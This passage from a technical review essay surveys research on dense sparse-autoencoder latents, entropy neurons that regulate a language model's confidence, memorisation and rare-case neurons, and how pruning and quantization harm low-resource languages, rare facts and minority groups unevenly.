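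Anthropic found dense features without pairs using a transcoder, which predicts the outputs of a model's MLP blocks instead of reconstructing its hidden states. The researchers looked at the ten densest of 30 million features and had plausible interpretations for six, including features for commas, for line breaks and for places where a sentence is unlikely to end. The two most opposite in meaning had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Dense features remained even though the researchers had expected them to split into rarer components with so many features available. This is further evidence that density isn't specific to one kind of autoencoder.

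### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then looked for the function of dense latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU autoencoders that Google had released. They identified six kinds.

| Kind | What it tracks | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context | The topic of the current passage | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go the expected way |
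| Entropy | A part of the hidden state that the output layer almost ignores | Over 20% of the encoder vector's length lies in that part |
| Initial letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as against words like "the" | AUROC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal component | The direction in which hidden states vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

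It makes sense for some of these latents to be active so often, because a model always needs to track roughly how far into a sentence it is, for instance to predict a full stop. The latents that track paragraphs did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, so they follow real paragraph structure and not just formatting.

The kinds of dense latents change with depth. Sentence, paragraph and part-of-speech latents are common in early layers, context latents in the middle, and letter and entropy latents at the end. In the last layer, 21 latents that promote or suppress an initial letter account for about a fifth of all dense latents.

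Context latents show that a useful latent can look meaningless. In one text, a pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference. The researchers pushed the model towards one latent or the other while it wrote, and a second language model judged which topic the continuation matched. The judge could not decide in 4% of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 71% when the examples came from other texts. The direction may therefore work as a slot that holds whatever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues cannot rule out an abstract property that is hard to name. Researchers commonly collect a latent's examples from many texts, and for a latent like this the examples would seem unrelated.

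The evidence for the other kinds is less direct, except for entropy latents. The evidence for position and part-of-speech latents is correlational, and the evidence for letter latents comes from reading the weights. Principal-component latents have a geometric description but no known function.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

The output layer of a language model multiplies the normalised final hidden state by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Some directions of the hidden state have almost no effect on any logit, and together they form the near-null space of the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small, this space makes up about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 dimensions.

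Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer that write almost exclusively to these directions and have unusually large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these neurons are presumably useful, even though a component that writes only to these directions looks useless. Earlier researchers had already named them entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens.

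They work through normalisation. Split the final hidden state into a part r that affects the logits and a part n in the near-null space, at right angles to it. Normalisation divides both by the overall size of the hidden state, so

logits ∝ W r / √(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²)

where W is the unembedding. Making n longer shrinks all the logits together. If r has length 10 and a neuron raises n from 0 to 10, the logits shrink to 71% of their former size. Three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 then change as follows:

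| | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.64 bits |
| n = 10 | 77% | 19% | 5% | 0.95 bits |

The order of the tokens stays the same, and only the model's confidence falls.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing individual neurons at their average values and measuring the change in the model's loss, then repeating the test with the normalisation divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, and nearly all of it in some cases, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. A common method that estimates a neuron's importance from its direct effect on the logits would therefore miss most of what these entropy neurons do.

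One of the six neurons slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model gives a wrong token high probability, for example when it predicts that "Mes" will continue as "Mesotherapy" but the text continues differently. When a passage repeats and GPT-2 assigns very high probability to the next token, keeping this neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average lowers the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The researchers found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B.

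Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism among dense latents. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.4% of latents align with the near-null space by their criterion, but three quarters of those are dense, and those dense ones make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. When the researchers removed the information along each of the most aligned directions, some removals changed the output entropy much more than the same procedure did for 50 random latents. Removing the most influential direction lowered the entropy, but much less when they froze the normalisation. The combined activity of this direction's latent and its antipodal partner also closely tracked the output entropy.

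This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to regulate its confidence. It doesn't quite show that the direction is essential, because Sun and colleagues measured entropy, not the quality of the predictions. Other latents in the near-null space hardly affected entropy. The researchers speculate that some of these latents carry the attention-sink signal, which earlier work had also linked to this space.

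### How much still depends on the tool

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rare features, but have no reliable way to tell these from truly dense ones. Their classification covers only one model, with one autoencoder size and one sparsity setting per layer.

Those settings matter. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes GPT-2 Small autoencoders that had many dense latents when 512 could be active at each token. The model's hidden state has only 768 dimensions, so an autoencoder with that many active latents can reconstruct it well by storing the directions of greatest variation. Its latents were also noticeably harder to interpret. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that the wrong L0, the average number of latents active per token, leads to incorrect features. The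 most extreme case in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is a JumpReLU autoencoder for a Pythia model, in which about 10% of the latents were active more than 90% of the time. The paper treats this case as pathological, and Dorrell's median argument can't explain latents that dense.

How often a latent is active also depends on the text. Dorrell describes a GPT-2 latent that responds to French loan words. It is rarely active in the English web text used to train the autoencoder but widely active in French Wikipedia. The model and autoencoder are the same in both cases, so a latent's frequency alone can't show that either is faulty.

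Some researchers have tried to train dense latents away. In an online discussion of JumpReLU autoencoders, one of their developers guessed that an L1 penalty would solve the problem, but had not checked. Dorrell's analysis uses that penalty and still predicts a dense pair for every dense quantity, at least in the ideal case. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

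penalty ∝ Σᵢ (fᵢ + fᵢ² / s)

The constant s sets the frequency above which the extra term dominates. If s is 0.1, a latent active on 1% of tokens gets a penalty of 0.011 instead of 0.01, while one active on 50% gets 3 instead of 0.5. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, adding the term largely eliminated dense latents. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and interpretability was equal or better once scores were weighted by frequency.

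Being able to remove dense latents with a penalty does not show that they were artefacts. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the latents might be the axes of a truly dense subspace. In that case, splitting them into latents that activate less often would raise interpretability scores but move the autoencoder further from the model's own features. One of the researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible", and that they had released the method as an idea for others to test. The retraining experiment in Gemma 2 2B strengthens the objection because it suggests that the dense subspace exists whether or not an autoencoder represents it with dense latents.

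## Do rare words and minority cases depend on a few specialised neurons?

A neuron that matters only for a rare word or an unusual photograph would do almost nothing on ordinary inputs, so deleting it would hardly change average accuracy. It can look suspicious because a backdoor neuron behaves the same way on ordinary inputs. Learning theory gives a reason to expect networks to devote some capacity to rare cases, and researchers have looked for the neurons that provide it.

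### Why a network may have to memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that good generalisation, meaning accuracy on new examples, can require memorisation. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, contains many species photographed from many angles. A few subpopulations are common and many others are rare, and a model may be unable to classify a rare one until it has seen at least one example of it.

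A small case shows why this leads to memorisation. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, drawn from data with two kinds of rare subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n photographs is

nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

| | Atypical subpopulations | Outlier subpopulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Number in the data | 100 | 1,000 |
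| Expected to appear exactly once | 37 | 10 |
| Share of new photographs that these cover | 3.7% | 0.01% |

A learner that memorises the labels of all 47 photographs that are the only examples of their subpopulations can classify an additional 3.7% of new photographs without guessing. Nearly all of this benefit comes from the 37 atypical photographs. However, one photograph isn't enough to determine whether its subpopulation is atypical or an outlier, so the learner has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones.

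Feldman proves a general version. If a learner gets some of these single examples wrong, each one adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training data. It is about 0.79/n in the case above. Feldman also calculated it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that guesses the labels of those subpopulations gets 90% of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this setting.

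The argument assumes that the rare example's label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. If a subpopulation has many other examples, memorising is unnecessary, and memorising a wrong label does harm. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

### What memorised photographs contribute

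Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They define the memorisation of training example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

Retraining a network without each example in turn would take millions of runs. The researchers instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had seen an example with those that had not. The same comparison shows how much a training photograph helps with any test photograph.

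About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The memorised examples were more useful than average even though they included outliers and mislabelled photographs.

In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph clearly improved accuracy on one test photograph of the same class. When they trained without the memorised photographs in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test photographs in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This drop accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some of this reflects a flaw in the dataset, because the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates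 or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar subjects from different sources.

These experiments removed training examples rather than neurons, so they don't show whether a few neurons hold the memorised information. They do suggest that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer. When the researchers kept a trained network's earlier layers and retrained only its last one, 38 examples counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

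### Neurons with exceptional influence on rare words

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, searched for rare-word neurons in the last MLP block of Pythia and GPT-2 models. They replaced each neuron's activation nᵢ with its average n̄ᵢ. If wᵢ is the vector through which the neuron writes to the hidden state x, the altered state is

x̃ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ

The neuron's influence is the average size of the resulting change in loss, the negative log probability of the correct token:

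Δloss(i) = E |loss(x) − loss(x̃)|

The researchers used about 25,000 tokens of web text. They counted a token as rare if its frequency was below the 15th percentile, after excluding the rarest tokens, which behaved erratically.

About 1% of neurons had exceptionally high influence on rare tokens. The influence of the next group followed a power law, meaning that it fell in proportion to a fixed power of the neuron's rank by influence. The remaining majority had almost no influence. For common tokens, there was no exceptional group, and the top neurons also followed the power law. The pattern appeared in both model families.

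A follow-up, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), puts the exceptional group at 15 to 20 neurons. Each neuron's influence exceeds the power law's prediction by more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, or more than about 1.65 times the predicted influence if the logarithm is natural. The models have no separate module for rare words. These neurons are no more clustered than random ones, and removing any single attention head affects them about as little as removing a random head.

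The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a neuron scores highly whether removing it makes rare tokens harder or easier to predict. A high influence score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron is useful. An earlier paper, Liu, Wang and Li's *Emergent Specialization* (2025), found both neurons that boost rare tokens and neurons that suppress them. Stolfo and colleagues had also found neurons that shift the probabilities of tokens according to their frequency. Such a neuron could strongly affect every rare word without storing anything about a particular one.

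Rare tokens are also harder to predict, which by itself makes their loss more sensitive to changes in the logits. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the correct token's logit by 0.1. The loss rises by about 0.005 if the model gave that token a probability of 95%, but by about 0.1, nearly 20 times as much, if the probability was 1%. Comparing rare tokens with common tokens that the model finds equally hard to predict would help separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

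The experiments cover only the last MLP block of older models with at most 2.8 billion parameters and do not test tasks such as answering questions. Liu describes the findings as correlational and leaves the question of whether the models need these neurons to future work.

Common patterns can also depend on very few neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make it continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The probability of the model's top prediction averaged 0.57, and zeroing all six neurons changed it by an average of 0.42. Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, because the others compensated. A search that removes one neuron at a time, as Liu and colleagues' does,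 would probably miss such a group. Finding no exceptional group for common tokens therefore doesn't show that common patterns are spread over many neurons.

Apparent specialisation can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the text, such as predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". From each model they extracted circuits, which are small sets of connections between heads and MLP blocks that suffice for the task. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But circuits extracted from one frequency range also worked on the others, and in the four larger models the connections shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". They did not look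 inside MLP blocks, so individual neurons might still specialise in rare words.

### Minority groups in Waterbirds

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for neurons that serve minority groups in image classifiers. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, asks a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water, so a classifier can do well on average by looking at the background. A standard network, ResNet-50, did badly on the exceptions:

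| Group | Training photographs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 69.64% | 56.98% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 97.63% | 96.26% |

The researchers use "neuron" to mean a channel, a set of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. They ranked the neurons by the size of either their weights or the gradient of a group's loss, then zeroed the top one, two or three. This shifted minority training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points, but majority training accuracy by at most 2.15 points. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy shifted by about 9 to 10 points for the minority group and by 0.2 to 5.3 points for the others.

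The contrast is less clear when measured in photographs rather than percentage points. The shift of 11.96 points corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. A shift of 2.15 points in either majority group involves at least as many photographs, so the channels do not affect minority photographs alone. The network's accuracy also suggests that it was close to undecided on many minority photographs, and almost any disturbance might change those predictions. Zeroing random channels as a control would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

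You and colleagues then compared the effects on training and test photographs. The table gives the size of the change, in percentage points, when they zeroed the channels with the largest weights.

| Channels zeroed | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
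| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

Test accuracy barely changes, which You and colleagues take as evidence that the channels memorise individual minority photographs and contribute little to recognising new ones. The results for waterbirds on land fit this interpretation well, although 10.72 points corresponds to only six photographs. The results for landbirds on water fit it poorly, since zeroing three channels changed test accuracy more than training accuracy.

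If the network relies on memorised photographs where it could have learned to look at the bird, discouraging this should improve its test accuracy on minorities. You and colleagues tried this by training the network alongside a copy of itself in which they had masked the top 0.01% of neurons. They rewarded the two for producing similar features from the same photograph, so the network had less reason to rely on the masked neurons. Test accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 64.0% to 80.9% in Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 55.6% in CelebA. (The Waterbirds baseline is the best version saved during standard training, which did much better on minorities than the network in the first table.)

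The improvement may not come only from discouraging reliance on these neurons, because the new training also changed the loss function and added a comparison between altered versions of each photograph. Accuracy reached only 71.3% with a more conventional loss function, and it fell to 55.0%, below the baseline, with half as many rounds of the new training. Masking random neurons in the copy would be a useful control here too. The remedy was further training, and deleting the channels from the finished network had little effect on test accuracy, so they are not defects that can be fixed by removing them.

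A part of a network can therefore be necessary for examples it has already seen and useless for new ones, and the difference shows up only on test data. This is consistent with Feldman's theory. When a rare subpopulation has a single training example, the network has to memorise it to handle similar new cases. The Waterbirds minorities have dozens of examples and a general rule that covers them all, so memorising each photograph works less well than learning the rule. But memorisation and generalisation are not always clearly separate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine rare features they have memorised to handle combinations they have never seen.

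### Neurons for particular languages

Languages with little training text are another kind of rare case, and researchers can remove the neurons specific to them and measure the effect on new text. *NeuronMoE* (2026) describes a common way to find such neurons, which is to measure how often each neuron is active in each language and calculate the entropy of those frequencies. Neurons with low entropy are classed as language-specific. For example, a neuron that is active on 40% of Vietnamese tokens but only 1% of English and Chinese tokens has an entropy of 0.32 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for one that is equally active in all three.

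In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether LLaMA2-7B needs the neurons that this method selects. They compared it with a relevance-based method, which traces the model's output back through the layers and assigns each neuron a share of the credit. They zeroed the same number of neurons for each method, then gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language, where guessing would score about 25%.

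| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, by activation | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, by relevance | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, as control for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese, by relevance | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, as control for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The model did slightly better on the Vietnamese test without the neurons that were mainly active in Vietnamese. Zeroing the neurons with high relevance to Vietnamese, however, lowered its Vietnamese score to chance level and its English score by more than 10 points. The model therefore needs these neurons for Vietnamese but doesn't use them only for that language. The relevance method failed for Chinese, where zeroing random neurons did more damage than zeroing the ones it selected.

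Other results show stronger specialisation. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes neurons in Llama-3-8B that respond to Hindi in its own script but not in Latin letters. Setting them to their average values multiplied the model's perplexity on Hindi text by 7.74. The neurons seem to respond to the script more than the grammar. In *Focusing on Language* (2025), researchers disabled the 2% of attention heads that mattered most to each language, excluding heads important to languages in general. This raised perplexity more than disabling random heads did, and almost every language was affected most by disabling its own heads.

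Locating these neurons has not made it easy to improve a model. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to transfer skills between languages by adjusting language-specific neurons brought inconsistent gains. One reason may be that many neurons serve several languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual definition of language-specific neurons overlooks this overlap.

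### Facts too rare to have a feature

A model may have no dedicated part for some rare knowledge. Merullo and colleagues, as summarised by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the language models OLMo and GPT-J developed a simple linear representation of a factual relation only if its subjects and objects appeared together often enough in the training text.

A sparse autoencoder is likely to add its own frequency threshold, below which a concept gets no latent. A latent reduces error only on the tokens where its concept appears. If the reduction is the same each time, a latent for a concept found on one token in a thousand reduces the average error a thousand times as much as a latent for a concept found on one in a million. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents is therefore likely to leave out the rarer concept, so a missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.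 The threshold will depend on the number of latents and the text used for training.

### Which of these parts are essential

The best evidence that a rare case depends on particular parts of a network comes from languages. The Hindi neurons in Llama-3-8B and the high-relevance neurons for Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B are essential for processing new text in those languages. The Waterbirds channels, by contrast, matter mainly for photographs the network was trained on. The decisive experiment for the rare-word neurons would be to ablate the whole top 1% together, record whether the loss rises or falls, and compare the result with ablating the same number of random neurons.

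## Who loses accuracy when a network is pruned?

Pruning deletes weights, neurons or larger parts of a network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, replaces the weights closest to zero with zero. Developers often prune in stages and train the remaining weights between stages. Sparsity is the share of weights deleted.

Developers usually judge a pruned network by its average accuracy, which can hide a large loss in a small group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data, and accuracy falls by 20 points on that group but stays the same on the rest. The average falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. If accuracy on the other 98% instead rises by 0.41 points, the average doesn't fall.

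Pruning can delete, unnoticed, parts of a network that serve only rare cases. Recent studies of language models have found losses well above 20 points in a language with little training text, but their findings conflict on how general the problem is.

### Languages with little training text

Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent crawl of the web, compared with 42.6% for English. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, pruned four models by deleting whole experts. Their method runs a sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and gives each expert j the score

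Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖

over the tokens x that the model sends to that expert. Here fⱼ(x) is the expert's output and gⱼ(x) is the weight the model gives it. The method deletes the lowest-scoring experts in every layer. An expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero and goes first.

With English calibration text, deleting a quarter of the experts cost a median of 1.7 points on an English reading test and 21.4 points on the same test in Lithuanian. One pruned version of Qwen3-30B still scored 93.3% in English, a loss of one point, but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, where guessing would score 25%. The choice of calibration text made most of the difference:

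| Calibration text | Extra points lost in Lithuanian, 25% of experts deleted | Extra points lost in Lithuanian, 50% deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| Lithuanian | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Half of each | 5.6 | 6.2 |

Despite the small gaps at 50%, models could still perform badly. Gemma 4, for instance, answered Lithuanian questions at chance level whichever text the researchers used, and it usually did no better on English questions.

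English comprehension was 2.5 points better on average with Lithuanian calibration than with English calibration. The two languages share most experts, and the two kinds of calibration keep 90 to 94% of the same ones. In the last layers, however, just eight experts receive 55 to 72% of the selections for Lithuanian text, compared with 19 to 39% for English. English calibration deletes some of these eight because they score low on English text, but they are probably essential for Lithuanian. Restoring only the deleted ones to an English-calibrated model would test this.

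Pandhare and Dhoka (2026) found a similar problem in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* when they deleted whole layers from three small models. They ranked layers by how much each one changes the hidden state's direction, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. Late layers scored 21 to 56% higher on Hindi, Marathi and Tamil than on English, so a ranking based on English underrates those layers for the other three languages. Deleting six of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B raised perplexity in the three Indian languages by an average of 89% with the English ranking and 31% with a ranking averaged over English, Hindi and Marathi.

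The same remedy made Tamil much worse in Llama-3.2-1B. Deleting two layers by the averaged ranking gave a Tamil perplexity about 17 times as high as deleting two by the English ranking. But even the English ranking multiplied perplexity in the Indian languages by about 16 on average, so both pruned models were badly damaged.

A pruned model that loses accuracy may still have the knowledge it needs to answer. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, a method that ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Of the Swahili questions that the intact model could answer both in its own words and from a list of options, there were 39% for which the pruned model could still pick the right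 option but could no longer write the answer, compared with 12% in English.

In such cases across all the languages, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Adding one example question and answer to the prompt cut the accuracy lost to pruning in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Ten random attempts produced the right answer for 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

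Quantization can also affect languages unequally. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that storing the weights of small models at 3 bits damaged perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Small corrections trained for each language closed 70 to 83% of the perplexity gap for languages in non-Latin scripts, but only 17 to 28% of the gap in accuracy on a knowledge test. Similarly, *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) found that calibrating pruning in the target language mainly preserves perplexity and doesn't reliably preserve task performance.

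Other results are more reassuring. Rasymas and Kvedaras note that earlier studies of expert pruning largely found that English calibration works well for languages with plenty of training text. *UniComp* (2026) found that compression harms other languages more than English, but does not consistently do extra harm to low-resource languages. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared the damage to English and other languages in 40 combinations of a practical task and a compressed model. Only nine showed a significant difference, all with more damage to the other languages. Eight of the nine came from a single task, in which answers in other languages could fail in a way that English answers could not. The calibration text in that study was at least 68% English but included other languages, which may have protected them.

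### Little-known facts

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether compression removes rare knowledge first. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models and 11 compression methods on questions about entities of high, medium and low popularity. For each group they calculated

retention = accuracy after compression / accuracy before

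Questions about popular entities remained the easiest, but usually had the lowest retention. Pruning a fixed number of weights in every small block left retention 23 to 40 points above the average for the least popular entities and 4 to 14 points below it for the most popular.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found that facts with rare answers disappear first. They damaged eight models in seven ways and recorded which facts survived, counting only those the intact model had answered correctly. For capital cities, the more often a country and its capital appeared together in a large collection of training text, the longer the fact survived (a median rank correlation of 0.42). Frequency hardly mattered when the model only had to look up a code in the prompt (0.08), so the effect seems to be about recall.

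They explain the disagreement by separating how common the entity in the question is from how common the answer is. The capital's frequency predicted whether the model still answered correctly after pruning, even when they held the country's frequency constant. The country's frequency did not predict this when they held the capital's frequency constant. A question about a rare entity can have a common answer, since an obscure person may come from a well-known country. Damaged models also shift towards common answers, which would sometimes make them right about obscure entities.

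Wang and Bagci also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to facts the intact model knew. Lucky guesses can therefore distort retention. Suppose a model knows 5% of the answers in one group and 40% in another, and guesses a further 5% correctly in each. If compression destroys half of its knowledge in both groups but doesn't affect the guesses, retention is 75% in the first group and 56% in the second. But guessing can't be the whole explanation unless lucky guesses are unusually likely to survive compression. Wu and colleagues also looked at answers the intact model had got right, and after mild layer removal the model still lost the smallest share of these for the least popular entities, 19% compared with 38 to 40% for the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

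Wang and Bagci's experiments also provide evidence about why rare knowledge is fragile. Four of the seven kinds of damage they tested were random, such as adding noise to the weights or silencing randomly chosen neurons. The facts that survived random damage tended to survive Wanda pruning too, with a median correlation of 0.69. Rare facts can therefore be lost first even when no pruning method has wrongly scored their neurons as useless. What makes an individual fact fragile is less clear, because the margin by which the intact model scored the right answer above the best wrong one barely predicted whether the fact would survive compression. The evidence on facts comes from two tasks with short answers.

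Two other studies suggest that the amount of compression matters. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that models retain broad academic knowledge better than detailed knowledge about particular people and characters. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that storing weights at 4 or 8 bits generally weakened factual recall, but not severely, and occasionally improved it.

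### Image classes that lose more than the average

Research on the uneven effects of pruning began with image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of sparsity and compared them with 30 unpruned ones to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between training runs.

For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, and tested whether the result differed between pruned and unpruned networks. They also looked for individual images affected by pruning. If most unpruned networks call an image a crab and most pruned ones call it a lobster, it counts as a "pruning identified exemplar", whether or not either label is right. The results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, were:

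| Weights pruned | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The test has a 5% threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. The number of affected classes is barely above that at 30% pruning, but far above it from 50% upwards. Some of the affected classes did better relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. For the images, comparing two separate populations of unpruned networks would show how many labels change by chance.

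Whether quantization does less uneven harm than pruning depends on how heavily one prunes. Hooker and colleagues conclude that it does less, because the most aggressive quantization they tested affected only 119 classes. But 30% pruning, which had the same average accuracy, affected 68.

The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, whose accuracy was 39.8% on a sample of them and 76.8% on the whole test set. Eighty-five people examined 1,230 images and judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They saw several objects in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. A changed prediction may be no loss if the image's label is wrong. But networks need to learn fine distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, and 44% of the affected images required one, compared with 9% of the others.

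Paganini (2020) studied the effect of class size in *Prune Responsibly*. She pruned image classifiers in several ways, producing 120,906 networks, and fitted a statistical model to their accuracy on each class. After accounting for sparsity and accuracy before pruning, she found that under-represented classes and classes with more complex images had lower accuracy after pruning.

In a smaller case study, she pruned a network that reads handwritten digits until only about 800 weights remained. Average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%, and the three groups of writers, which included high school students and government employees, lost similar amounts. But comparing groups can miss very unequal losses between individuals. The network's accuracy on one person's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%.

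### Blond men in CelebA

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, examined which social groups lose accuracy when a network is pruned. They trained networks to classify celebrities in the CelebA dataset as blond or not blond. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%.

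The researchers highlight the false positive rate, the share of people who are not blond but whom the network calls blond. It rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, relative to its original value. They link this difference to the small number of blond men and conclude that pruning sacrifices rare attributes to preserve overall performance. Converting their relative changes into rates gives a less clear picture:

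| Error | Group | Intact | 95% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called blond by mistake | Men | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Called blond by mistake | Women | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond but not recognised | Men | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond but not recognised | Women | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | Men | 2.37% | 2.95% |
| All errors | Women | 7.15% | 8.91% |

The false positive rate covers only men who are not blond, and they are not a rare group. The third row shows that the network failed to recognise most blond men even before pruning. Pruning then lowered its accuracy by about 5 points for blond men and nearly 8 for blond women. Total errors rose by almost the same proportion for men and women. The evidence that pruning hurts the smaller group is stronger for age, since errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

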